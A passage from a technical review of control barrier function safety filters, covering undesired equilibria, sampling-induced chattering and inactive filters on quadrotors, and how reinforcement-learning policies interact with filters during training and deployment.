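They prove that if the first controller stabilises the nominal loop and the steps are small enough, every later controller does too. The proof does not use the trajectory cost, so the result holds even when the gradient estimate is poor, and a designer can stop training at any iteration and still have a controller that stabilises the nominal loop. The convergence result is weaker. If the gradient error is bounded, some iterate comes close to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, but that point may be only a local optimum. A stable nominal loop makes the goal locally stable under the filter but does not rule out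 traps elsewhere, so the evidence about those comes from the simulations.

All three experiments use the planar robot x′ = u, with α starting at 5. In the first, the safe set is a disc and the starting states lie on a circle inside it. The initial controller created two undesired equilibria on the boundary. One was stable, and a region of starting states converged to it. After training, no undesired equilibrium was observed, and all simulated trajectories stayed in the disc and reached the goal.

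In the second experiment, trajectories start on a circle around one round obstacle. Before training, some ended at a stable equilibrium on the obstacle. After training, all trajectories reached the goal, in a pattern that suggests a single unstable equilibrium.

The third has five rotated ellipses inside a rectangular workspace. They merged all the constraints into one smooth function,

h̃ = −(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(−βhⱼ), with β = 5,

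which is never larger than the smallest hⱼ, so staying safe for h̃ implies staying safe for every constraint. The smoothing costs some space. Where two ellipses are equally close, h̃ is lower than either function by log(2)/5 ≈ 0.14, which is like enlarging each ellipse by about 7 percent. The initial controller led to three stable undesired equilibria, one near the top-right corner of the workspace and two on obstacles, and they observed one unstable one. After training, undesired equilibria remained, but all were unstable, and every sampled trajectory reached the goal.

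The first two tests are easier than they look, because u = −x solves both. In a disc that contains the goal, this controller points inwards at every boundary point, and around a round obstacle it leaves a single saddle. These tests do show that the optimiser can find such a controller from a bad initialisation. The third test is more informative, because an elongated obstacle across the robot's path can trap it even under u = −x. The evidence from this test is a plot of trajectories for one layout, with no success rates or repeated training runs.

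An equilibrium can remain after training even if no sampled trajectory converges to it. In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues report one undesired equilibrium before training, a stable one. But a bounded obstacle always has one more saddle than traps, so there must also have been two saddles, which almost no trajectory converges to. Sampling can also miss small traps. If 0.1 percent of starting states led to a trap, a batch of 512 would miss it about 60 percent of the time. For a round boundary, the equilibrium equation reduces to one trigonometric equation in the angle, so a designer could check the trained gain exactly.

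### What tuning cannot remove

Because of the topological obstruction, any continuous controller has at least one undesired equilibrium around a bounded obstacle. The minimum rises with several obstacles, and the earlier counting of cuts gives one extra saddle for each obstacle if the obstacles don't touch each other or the outer wall. If the five ellipses still met this condition after smoothing, there were at least eight saddles alongside the three traps before training, and at least five saddles remained afterward.

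Tuning can do less about equilibria at corners than about those on smooth boundaries. Reis and colleagues show that an equilibrium must be stable if as many barrier boundaries meet there as there are state variables. This is because each barrier function decays at a rate set by its own CBF gain, and together these functions account for every direction in which the state could move. Tuning therefore cannot turn such an equilibrium into a saddle and can only stop the corner from being an equilibrium.

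For example, suppose two posts of radius 1 overlap, with centres at (2, 0.6) and (2, −0.6). Under u = −x, the robot gets trapped in the notch at (2.8, 0), and a higher gain only pushes it harder into the notch. The controller u = (−x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂) also pushes the robot sideways, so it slides out of the notch and around the lower post. One unwanted equilibrium remains, a saddle on the upper post at about (2.15, 1.59).

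With a linear plant, one input and a flat constraint, tuning has even less effect, because the invariant zeros depend only on the plant and the constraint. Training the spring's controller through its filter could enlarge the region from which the mass returns, but the saddle would stay at (2, 0). For obstacles, Tan and Dimarogonas suggest controllers that switch between modes, or barrier functions that change with time, and list both as open problems.

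## Sampled and physical implementations: chattering and inactive filters

The proofs so far assume that the filter recomputes its command continuously. On a real machine, a computer measures the state every T seconds, solves the quadratic program once, and holds the result until the next measurement (a zero-order hold). Between measurements, the plant therefore runs on a command that the filter checked for an earlier state. The state can leave the safe set during this time, and the command can chatter (switch rapidly between nominal and corrected values).

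### Between two samples

In a simple example, a robot moves along a line with x′ = u, at distance h from a wall, and its nominal controller drives it towards the wall at speed c. The filter permits an approach speed of up to αh, so the nominal command passes as long as h is at least c/α. If the state is sampled at exactly h = c/α, the robot holds speed c for the whole sampling interval T and ends up at distance c/α − cT. It never crosses the wall's position if αT ≤ 1, but it can overshoot by c(T − 1/α) if αT is larger. Above αT = 2, each correction near the wall overshoots by more than the original error, and the robot keeps jumping back and forth. This fits the rule of thumb in *Forward Invariance in Trajectory Spaces for Safety-critical Control* (2024) that α should stay far below 1/T, which for a 10-millisecond interval means far below 100 per second.

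A small gain is not enough for every plant and safe set. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) therefore adds a margin to the barrier condition to cover what can happen before the next sample. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, derive one from a Taylor expansion. If M bounds the second derivative of h during the interval, h can fall below its straight-line forecast by at most MT²/2. For relative degree one, their condition is

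h′ ≥ −(1 − e^(−αT))h/T + MT/2,

which becomes the ordinary condition as T shrinks. They tested it on a simulated wheeled robot. Margins of this kind cost performance, and Garg and colleagues warn that many safe trajectories fail the standard version.

### Where the input drops out of the condition

The filter restricts the command only through the term bᵀu in h′, where b = gᵀ∇h as before (written L_g h in the literature). *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2025; *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, January 2026 issue) analyses what happens where b is zero or nearly zero. One example is a cart with x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = u, whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must stay in the ellipse h = 1 − x₁² − 2x₂² ≥ 0. Here b = −4x₂, which is zero whenever the cart is at rest. At those states, h does not have the relative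 degree of one that the filter's design assumes.

Suppose the cart is at rest at the left tip of the ellipse, (−1, 0), at a sampling instant, and the nominal command is −1. The barrier condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 for every command, so the filter passes −1. After an interval T, the velocity is −T and h is about −3T². The condition now requires u ≥ 1/2 + 3αT/4, so the command jumps from −1 to more than +0.5. After two intervals at about that level, the velocity is back near zero and the filter passes −1 again. The cart chatters, moving slightly further out of the safe set with each cycle.

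The filter can also be inactive when b is small but nonzero. If the actuator limits the command to |u| ≤ ū, every command within that limit satisfies the barrier condition wherever |b|ū < αh + ∇hᵀf.

An ideal continuous filter would bring the cart to rest at the tip without chattering, as the command faded to zero. But the slower the cart moves, the more steeply the filter's command depends on the velocity. Near the tip, at speed w, the slope is about 1/(2w), so a command held for an interval T overshoots once w drops below T/4. A shorter interval delays the chattering and makes the motion smaller, but no positive T removes it. The earlier theorems do not cover this ellipse because they assume a strict CBF, and at the tips no input satisfies the CBF condition with strict inequality.

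Adding a sampling margin worsens the problem. At zero velocity, h′ is zero for every command, so the tightened condition has no solution once h is below about MT/(2α). *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead constrains the value of h at the end of a sampling interval, because a command held for the whole interval does affect h. However, such predictive constraints are usually nonlinear in the command, so the filter can no longer solve a simple quadratic program.

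States with b = 0 are common. Suppose a system has one input, a constant input vector B and a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary. At the point of the set farthest along any direction c perpendicular to B, the gradient of h is parallel to c, so b is zero. Brunke and colleagues state the result for any constant input matrix, but it holds only when there are fewer independent inputs than state variables. The robot x′ = u in a disc has as many inputs as state variables, and b is zero only at the centre.

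### Tests in simulation and on a quadrotor

In 2024, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, had already demonstrated the failure on a linear plant with an elliptical safe set. The simulated plant, which they fitted to quadrotor data, was

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −0.09x₁ + 0.10x₂ + 18.09u,

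with h = 1 − 1.31x₁² − 4x₂², a CBF gain of 1, a sampling interval of one millisecond and a constant nominal command of −0.1. The filtered state left the safe set, and the command swung between −3.20 and 2.04. Resting at the boundary would have taken a command of about −0.004.

The nominal command was small, so it doesn't explain these swings. With one input, the filter's correction is −η/b, so even a slight shortfall in the condition requires a very large correction when b is close to zero. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (2023) gives conditions under which the command grows without bound as the state approaches a point where b is zero, even inside a bounded safe set.

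The hardware test used a Crazyflie 2.1, a 33-gram quadrotor, moving only vertically. The nominal controller set the thrust 5 percent below the quadrotor's weight, and the filter was meant to keep it off the floor. With the ordinary filter, the quadrotor left the safe set while its thrust varied from 14 percent below its weight to 37 percent above. The reported sampling interval is 0.167 seconds, or six updates a second. This may be a misprint for 0.0167, since the later flights ran at 60 hertz.

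They tried three remedies on both the simulated plant and the quadrotor:

- A penalty proportional to 1/‖b‖² pulls the command towards a known safe backup wherever b is small. In simulation this stopped the chattering. In flight it reduced the thrust swing from 51 to about 2 percent of the quadrotor's weight, with no violation. The designer has to supply the backup controller.
- Rotating the ellipse by 30 degrees moves the points where b is zero away from where the cart or quadrotor comes to rest. Neither test showed chattering or a violation of the rotated set. But a rotated ellipse is a different safety requirement and may not be a valid CBF. For the cart, a tilt one way makes the state drift inwards at the critical boundary points, while a tilt the other way makes it drift outwards, and no input can stop it.
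- Several flat constraints, seven in simulation and five in flight, replace the ellipse and keep b away from zero. The chattering stopped, but the new set was much smaller. The quadrotor briefly left the new set, though it stayed inside the original one.

The journal paper generalises the third idea by using several curved barrier functions. The cart was first simulated with a single barrier function, h = 1 − x₁² − 2x₂², a gain of 2, a constant nominal command of −1 and |u| ≤ 2. The filter chattered and violated the constraint even at 10 kilohertz. Brunke and colleagues then replaced the ellipse with the overlap of two larger ellipses, centred at velocities of −1.27 and +1.33. Each function has b = 0 only at its own centre velocity, which lies outside the overlap. The command became smooth and the state stayed safe, but the safe area shrank by about a fifth.

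This remedy removes the chattering but not the equilibrium. The cart's equations give a stable equilibrium under the two-function filter at about (−0.96, 0), with rates of −2 and −1.6.

The paper also derives a bound on the sampling interval that guarantees safety. At 10 kilohertz, the bound requires tightening the two functions by only 0.0002 and 0.0007. At 100 hertz, the tightened program had no solution. Without tightening, the simulation at 100 hertz looked much like the one at 10 kilohertz, but its safety was not guaranteed.

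In flight, both filters ran at 60 hertz on a quadrotor with a nonlinear model and a position controller that tracked an unsafe path. The single filter oscillated and let the quadrotor leave the safe set, while the two-function filter kept it inside.

These tests provide good evidence that the inactive-filter failure occurs on hardware and that several designs reduce it. They provide almost no evidence about convergence, because every nominal controller pushed towards the boundary or followed a path across it, so stopping at the boundary was the correct outcome. The tests did not measure whether the vehicle would still reach a safe goal, or from which starting states.

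### Smoothing the command or the measurements

Smoothing the command can reduce chattering, which wears out actuators, but smoothing it after the safety filter would invalidate the filter's check. *Ensuring Safe and Smooth Control in Safety-Critical Systems* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) includes the smoothing in the plant model. The applied input u_f follows u_f′ = (ν − u_f)/τ, and the safety filter chooses ν using a barrier condition one order higher than it would need without smoothing.

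In a simulation with a time step of 0.1 seconds, a wheeled robot steered round an obstacle. The new design reached the target, and the plots show smoother commands than those of an ordinary high-order filter, but smoothness was not measured numerically and the design was not tested on hardware. A third filter, which penalised changes between consecutive commands, found no admissible input when the robot started at a heading of 15 degrees, though it succeeded at 30. The new design adds the time constant τ and further gains to tune.

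Smoothing the command doesn't restore the filter's influence where b is zero, because the coefficient of ν in the new condition is the old coefficient of u divided by τ, so it is zero at the same states. In the simpler example, a robot with constant speed and steering as its only input, this happens when the robot heads straight for the obstacle's centre.

Smoothing the measurements can disable the safety filter everywhere. In tests reported in *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), a smoothing filter placed before the barrier calculation removed the input from the safety condition at every moment. The command stopped chattering, but none of the runs was safe, and the mean violation was 176 metres deep. Smoothing inside the barrier function kept the input in the condition. With a Bessel filter, a standard low-pass design, 92 percent of runs were safe, and its delay postponed full braking.

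### Looking further ahead

A predictive safety filter plans a sequence of future inputs that satisfies the constraints and brings the system to a known safe set, applies the first input, and then plans again. The usual version minimises only the first correction to the controller's command, so it chatters for much the same reason as a myopic CBF filter. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) instead minimise a weighted sum of the next M corrections. They predict the nominal commands by running the controller on a model of the plant. This requires a controller that can be queried at predicted states, so it works for a neural network but not for a human pilot.

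The simulations used a cart with a pole at 15 hertz, with one linear controller and two policies trained by reinforcement learning. The longer horizon cut the rate of change of the input by up to 73 percent and the largest correction by up to 52 percent. Solving the program took 7 percent longer for M = 2 and 60 percent longer for M = 10. The simulations included only starting states from which the one-step filter already kept the system safe, so they give little evidence about harder starts.

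The hardware test used a Crazyflie 2.0 quadrotor with a linear controller, not a learned policy. The desired path swung 1.5 metres to either side, but the filter had to keep the quadrotor within 0.75 metres. With M = 10, the oscillation near the boundary fell from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres peak to peak. The table gives averages over five flights per filter.

| Filter | Rate of change of input (m/s) | Size of corrections (m) | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
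|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – |
| One-step | 30.26 | 2.96 | 76 |
| One-step with smoothness penalty | 15.86 | 2.67 | 299 |
| M = 5 | 13.69 | 2.51 | 175 |
| M = 10 | 6.18 | 2.03 | 194 |

With the longer horizon, the filter intervenes earlier and more often, but more gently. As in the CBF flights, the target path was unsafe, so the results do not measure convergence to a safe goal.

### Sampling chatter or a limit cycle?

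In a flight log, chattering caused by sampling can look like a limit cycle of the continuous system. An experimenter can tell them apart by shortening the sampling period T and changing nothing else. Each cycle of chattering still takes roughly the same number of samples, so the chattering speeds up as T shrinks, and the state moves less. A limit cycle stays roughly the same size and takes roughly the same time to repeat. The three-state chain that Kiss and colleagues constructed would still repeat about every 1.3 time units.

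Looking only at the command can be misleading. For the cart at the tip of its ellipse, the command jumps between −1 and about +0.5 however short the sampling interval T is, while the velocity swing shrinks in proportion to T. The experimenter should therefore compare the period and size of the state's motion.

If the hardware cannot sample faster, a second test is to keep T fixed and change how the command is calculated. *Analysis of explicit and implicit discrete-time equivalent-control based sliding mode controllers* (2013) compares two methods in simulation for sliding-mode control, in which the command switches sign across a surface. With the explicit method, which uses the current sample, the command kept switching between −1 and 1 after the disturbance had vanished. With the implicit method, which chooses a command consistent with the state at the end of the interval, the command went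 to zero.

An oscillation that persists at a shorter sampling interval may be a limit cycle of the ideal model, but actuator lag, delay and model error can also cause one. In *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (2021), the error term due to sampling vanishes as the sampling interval T goes to zero, but other error terms remain. Simulating the model with a very short step and no delay would help separate these causes.

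None of the flights described here includes a comparison of sampling rates, and the cause of the oscillation under the predictive filter is unresolved. The quadrotor's speed limit was 0.5 metres per second, so moving 16.3 centimetres and back takes at least 0.65 seconds, or about 16 samples at the model's rate of 25 hertz. That is much slower than switching at every sample. Repeating the flight at a different sampling rate would show whether the period of the oscillation depends on that rate.

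## What the theory says when the policy is learned

Replacing the textbook controller with a trained network has little effect on the filter's safety proof, which requires a valid h, an exact model and a command that varies smoothly enough with the state. The stability proofs require further assumptions. Mestres and colleagues also assume that the nominal loop has a single equilibrium to which every trajectory converges. Learned policies rarely come with such a guarantee, so only some of the earlier conclusions carry over.

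### What a trained network provides

Most networks that output a continuous command are locally Lipschitz, because they combine matrix multiplications with functions such as tanh or max(0, z). Their slope can still be very steep. The property fails if the policy picks from a short list of actions, draws its command at random, or reads a sensor whose output jumps. If the network has memory, the memory counts as part of the state.

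Global stability is harder to obtain. Reinforcement learning tries actions and adjusts the policy to increase the total numerical reward, and policies trained this way often lack stability guarantees. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) proposes as a certificate a function that may rise for a few steps, provided that a weighted combination of its values over several steps falls. The function combines the estimate of future reward that training already produces with a neural network correction.

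Most certificates for neural controllers are local. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) points out that with limits on the state or input, a globally stabilising controller may not exist. The verification tool in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) works on a box around the equilibrium and certifies a region of attraction inside it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) similarly checks that the Lyapunov function V decreases throughout a chosen region, then keeps only a set {V < c} that fits inside that region.

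If the closure of the certified set is bounded and lies strictly inside the safe set, a large enough CBF gain keeps the filter inactive throughout the certified set, so the local certificate remains valid. The earlier proof that trajectories around an obstacle stay bounded does not require global stability. It uses V only on the boundary of one region that contains the obstacle and the starting states, so in continuous time a certificate that covers that boundary is enough.

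None of this shows what happens where the filter does act. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* notes that earlier work on stabilising learned controllers with Lyapunov functions does not address how those controllers interact with a CBF filter. The paper leaves nonlinear nominal controllers to future work.

### Which conclusions survive

Every equilibrium of the filtered system is still either an equilibrium under the policy alone or on the boundary of the safe set. This result carries over to learned policies almost unchanged because the earlier argument applies to one state at a time. It needs an exact model and a correction that exists at that state, but not a stable policy.

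The filter is inactive near the policy's own equilibria inside the safe set, as it is near the goal, so they remain equilibria and are just as attractive with the filter on. The same is true of a periodic orbit that the policy follows inside the safe set, provided that the gain is high enough to keep the filter inactive along it. The earlier theorem that a high gain rules out limit cycles in the plane therefore doesn't hold for such a policy, because the proof relies on nominal trajectories reaching the goal.

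The count of saddles and traps holds under weaker conditions than global stability. Suppose a planar policy moves the state inwards everywhere on some large circle around the obstacle, and all equilibria are isolated with nonzero rates. Count −1 for each saddle and +1 for each other equilibrium. By the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, the total inside the circle is +1 for the unfiltered loop and 0 for the filtered one, because the obstacle leaves a hole. If none of the policy's own equilibria lies inside the obstacle, they contribute +1 in both cases. The equilibria added by the filter must then total −1, so it adds one more saddle than traps, as before. But if the policy's only equilibrium inside the obstacle is an attracting point, the filter adds equal numbers of saddles and traps.

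### A three percent error that creates a trap

Even when the count survives, a small error in the policy can change how many equilibria there are and which ones attract. With k₁ = k₂ = 1, the robot slides round the post at θ′ = 2 sin θ, and the point (3, 0) behind it is a saddle. Suppose a network imitates this controller but makes an error of −0.1 sin(30θ) along the surface. The error is at most 0.1, about 3 percent of the nominal speed at the saddle, which is 3. The motion along the surface becomes

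θ′ = 2 sin θ − 0.1 sin(30θ).

For small θ this is θ′ ≈ 2θ − 3θ = −θ, so the robot now returns to (3, 0). That point has changed from a saddle to a stable equilibrium, with a new saddle on either side at about 0.05 radian, or 2.9 degrees. If the error and the filter's action are both confined to a thin layer around the post, robots get stuck when they start beyond the post in a wedge about 1.9 degrees wide, as seen from the goal. With the exact controller, only robots on the axis got stuck.

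The slope of the error matters as much as its size. An error of −ε sin(mθ) turns the saddle into a trap when εm exceeds 2, so an error with ε = 0.1 and m = 10 leaves it a saddle. Training a network to match a controller's commands limits the error at the states in the training data, but doesn't directly limit its slope. If the error and its slope are both small enough compared with the rates of the exact system, the number and types of equilibria stay the same.

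A small error can create only a small trap in this example. At a resting point the error has to cancel 2 sin θ, which is possible only within about ε/2 radian of the axis. A small error has a larger effect when the exact system is already close to having a trap. With k₂ = 2.9, just below the threshold of 3, the same ripple of 0.1 creates three traps and four saddles, and almost every robot that touches the post within 17 degrees of the axis gets stuck.

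### A wrong model moves the resting point

The filter itself may rely on a learned model of the plant. Let e be the velocity that this model predicts at a state where the real plant is at rest. An active filter makes the barrier condition hold with equality for the predicted motion, so ∇hᵀe + αh = 0, and therefore

h = −∇hᵀe / α.

If the model predicts motion away from the boundary when there is none, ∇hᵀe is positive and the plant comes to rest outside the safe set, where h is negative. If it predicts motion towards the boundary instead, the plant stops inside the safe set, short of the boundary, where h is positive.

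Suppose a draught pushes the robot towards the post at a speed of 0.1 and the model omits it. To stand still, the robot must drive away from the post at 0.1, so the model predicts that it is moving away at that speed. With the squared-distance h and α = 1, the robot comes to rest about 0.095 inside the forbidden disc. If the draught blows the other way, the robot stops about 0.105 outside the disc. Raising α to 10 reduces both offsets to about 0.01.

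When the model is wrong, both the gain and the choice of h can move a resting point on the boundary, which neither can do when the model is exact. If h were the plain distance to the centre minus one, the robot would rest 0.1 inside the disc rather than 0.095. Raising the gain reduces the offset, but the sampling interval limits how high the gain can be.

An engineer who knows a bound M on the error in h′ can instead require h′ + αh ≥ M for the predicted motion. The plant then rests somewhere between h = 0 and h = 2M/α, which is safe but may be farther from the boundary. A stall at positive h could therefore be the policy's own resting point or one that the filter creates because its model is wrong or cautious. The engineer can tell which from a record of the filter's corrections, because the correction is zero at the policy's own resting point.

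### Training inside the filter

So far the policy has been fixed before the filter is added, but a policy can also learn with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning with an ideal filter does not reduce the best achievable reward.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent in state s takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Some states count as failures, and the agent must avoid them with probability one. Many other formulations of safe reinforcement learning only limit the expected number or cost of failures.

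Let Ω be the largest set of non-failure states in which some policy can remain forever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the next state in Ω. Oh and colleagues call a filter φ perfect if φ(s, a) is always a safe action and the filter leaves every safe action unchanged. In the filtered decision process, the filter is part of the environment. The agent proposes a, the environment carries out φ(s, a), and the agent receives the reward for φ(s, a).

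The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, training starts in Ω, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Under these assumptions, every trajectory during training stays in Ω. An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one, if its usual conditions on step sizes and exploration still hold. If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible from every state in Ω, and the same filter stays on at deployment, then the policy's return is also within ε of the best that any safe policy can achieve.

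The proof of optimality compares two equations for the best return V. In the filtered process,

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state after φ(s, a) and E denotes the average over its possible values. As a ranges over all proposals, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe actions, because the filter outputs nothing else and leaves each of them unchanged. The maximum is therefore the same as the maximum over safe actions in the original problem. The two equations are identical, and since γ is below one they have the same unique bounded solution.

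A CBF program isn't a perfect filter in this sense, because it also changes safe commands that bring the state towards the boundary faster than the gain allows. This is how it stopped the mass on the spring from returning safely from x₁ = −1. The proof still works for a discrete-time version of the program if "meets the barrier condition" replaces "safe", as long as some action always meets that condition. The learned optimum is then the best policy that meets the barrier condition, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

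### Does the best policy avoid stalling?

The theorem concerns reward, and whether a stall is suboptimal depends on the reward. If the reward rate is minus the robot's squared distance from the goal, a robot waiting at (3, 0) loses 9 per unit of time forever, and a short detour round the post is clearly better.

Suppose instead that the robot receives R on reaching the goal, pays c for every step it moves and pays nothing for standing still. A detour of N steps is worthwhile only if

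γᴺR > c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ).

Oh and colleagues train their task policies with a discount of γ = 0.99. At that discount, a detour of 100 steps is optimal only if R is at least 173 times c, and a detour of 300 steps only if R is at least about 1,940 times c. If R is smaller, the optimal policy is to stay behind the post, and perfect training would produce that policy.

The best safe policy can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. When the mass on the spring starts beyond x₁ = 2, every safe policy diverges. The theorem guarantees a return as good as that of the best safe policy, so the optimal policy diverges too.

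### Does training find the best policy?

The convergence proofs that Oh and colleagues cite cover methods such as Q-learning with a finite table of values. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, note that practical methods rarely find optimal policies when states and actions are continuous. They also identify a difficulty they call action aliasing. If the filter replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one, many proposals lead to the same action and the same reward.

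Behind the post, at (3, 0), the filter changes the proposals (−1, 0), (−3, 0) and (−10, 0) to (0, 0). The critic, the network that estimates the return of each action, should therefore give all three the same value. Pushing less hard into the post brings no improvement, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The sideways part of the proposal still affects the motion, but exactly on the axis, left and right are equally good. If the estimated return is smooth there, its sideways gradient is also zero. In a trap, the current policy also undoes any small sideways step, so the learner has to explore far enough to leave the trap before it gets a lasting benefit.

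When the system has one input and one constraint, the policy's nominal command has no effect while the filter is active. An accurate critic therefore gives no gradient at those states, and the policy can improve only by changing what it does before the filter intervenes.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or the last layer of the policy. The two arrangements can still train differently. When the filter is in the environment, a perfect critic's estimate does not change along the direction the filter removes, but an imperfect critic's errors may happen to help. When the filter is a differentiable layer in the policy, the gradient in that direction is always zero. In an example with one fixed state of a simulated quadrotor, 50 gradient steps led to the best safe action without a filter, but not with the filter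 in either place. Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the two arrangements give identical updates for stochastic policies that learn from estimates of each state's value.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as w times the squared size of the filter's correction. This encourages the policy to propose safe actions itself. Markgraf and colleagues say that the penalty changes the objective, which is true for any policy that triggers the filter. But it doesn't lower the best achievable return if the policy can represent every safe choice, because a policy that directly proposes what the filter would have output gets the same task reward and incurs no penalty. A policy that adds random noise to its actions may still keep away from the boundary to avoid penalties caused by the noise.

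The penalty doesn't necessarily remove a stall. At (3, 0), the policy u = −x incurs a penalty of 9w per step because the filter cancels a command of size 3. A policy that outputs zero there incurs no penalty, but the system still stays at (3, 0). If training produces this policy, the resting point remains, but it now comes from the policy rather than the filter.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

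The equilibrium theorems describe how the filter affects a given nominal controller, while the optimality theorem covers a policy that can adapt to the filter. With gains of 1 and 5, the filtered robot has a trap behind the post, and with equal gains it doesn't, so a learner that can choose the gains may be able to avoid the trap. The optimality theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that is trained without the filter and gets one only at deployment.

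The topological obstruction around a bounded obstacle applies only to continuous feedback, whereas Oh and colleagues also allow policies that jump. Directly behind the post, the best policy turns left or right, and its command jumps across the axis. A continuous network can only replace the jump with a steep transition, which has a resting point somewhere within it. If stalling reduces the reward enough, the network cannot be within a small ε of optimal at every state. However, training usually maximises the average return over random starting states, and the few states that lead to a saddle have almost no effect on that average.

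A policy that jumps between actions can be vulnerable to measurement noise near the states where it jumps. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022) examines an obstacle-avoidance policy trained with deep Q-learning, which chooses from a finite set of actions. The policy had critical points in front of the obstacle, where a small change in the measured position can switch the side it steers toward. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, the vehicle avoided the obstacle from a starting point slightly off the centre line but crashed from one on the line. A working safety filter should prevent the crash, but the vehicle could then stall in front of the obstacle while its command keeps switching sides.

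*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the optimality theorem to competitive games between two robots. Equilibrium here means a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, rather than a resting point of a plant. With perfect filters, a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe strategies for both players. As before, the proof relies on the fact that a perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so any better safe strategy would already have been available in the filtered game.

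### Filters with a learned fallback

Wu and colleagues note that conventional CBF filters need known dynamics, and that for nonlinear plants engineers have to construct h case by case. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, the policy receives 40 or 72 sensor readings from a simulated car, depending on the task, but no equations for the car's dynamics. In practice, their filters therefore replace the CBF program with a second policy, the fallback, trained only to stay safe, and a learned safety value that estimates how well the fallback can do so. Dynamic programming on a grid would compute this value reliably, but it does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables.

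One version of the filter checks the learned safety value at each step. It passes the proposed action if the value is high enough and otherwise substitutes the fallback's action. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no formal guarantee, because the learned value may be wrong. The other version simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and passes the action only if the simulated car comes almost to a stop without a failure. Since a stopped car stays safe in these tasks, this version is valid if the simulation is accurate. It can still reject a safe action when the fallback is not good enough to stop the car in time, so it isn't perfect in the theorem's sense either.

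These filters replace the whole command instead of making the smallest correction, so the command can jump. The relation h′ = −αh no longer holds when the filter acts, and new resting points need not lie on the boundary. The results about the eigenvalue −α and the count of saddles and traps don't apply. The topological obstruction doesn't apply either, but the robot may still fail to reach the goal.

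A resting point now depends on what the fallback does. Oh and colleagues report that near obstacles their fallback learned either to slow to a stop or to rotate in place until the obstacles were out of sight. If the car has stopped in front of a pillar and the task policy proposes driving forward, the filter rejects the proposal and the fallback keeps the car still. If neither policy has memory or randomness, this repeats at every later step, and the car stays there even though there is still space between it and the pillar. A fallback that rotates might free the car by giving the task policy a new view, or the task policy might turn back towards the pillar and repeat the cycle.

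Wu and colleagues use a filter between these two types. It applies a barrier-style condition to a learned safety value, so it intervenes more smoothly than a filter that switches to the fallback. The zero level of that value is only an estimate of the safe set's boundary, so even a resting point at that level can lie on either side of the true boundary.

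## Experiments on learned policies with and without the filter in training

Researchers have combined neural policies with safety filters in three ways. They add a filter after training, keep one in place during both training and deployment, or train with one and then remove it. They mostly measure how often the system stays safe and how much reward it collects. These measures show how much safety or reward is lost with each arrangement, but not why. A robot that stays safe but collects little reward could be stuck at an equilibrium created by the filter, oscillating, moving slowly, or following a poor policy.

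### A filter added after training

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct test of adding a filter after training, using simulated games. In one version, a four-legged robot tries to cross a line within a time limit while another robot defends it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues trained four kinds of policy without a filter, each using a different method to discourage violations. The methods were ending the episode, subtracting a penalty, limiting expected violations at each update (constrained policy optimisation, CPO), and adapting a penalty to a violation budget. They then played each policy with and without the same learned filter. They also trained a fifth kind of policy with the filter in place.

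The table gives percentages for this game, with standard deviations across five training seeds (random numbers that set the network's initial weights and its exploration). Each figure comes from 31,200 games.

| Training | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1 ± 12.5 | 46.0 ± 3.4 | 69.7 ± 18.5 | 69.1 ± 7.6 |
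| Fixed penalty | 51.4 ± 6.3 | 41.6 ± 2.4 | 68.9 ± 8.6 | 76.6 ± 3.0 |
| CPO | 22.3 ± 2.3 | 30.6 ± 2.3 | 46.9 ± 5.2 | 71.4 ± 4.4 |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0 ± 12.9 | 49.5 ± 5.0 | 67.6 ± 18.2 | 75.7 ± 5.4 |
| Through the filter | – | 77.5 ± 2.8 | – | 87.9 ± 2.4 |

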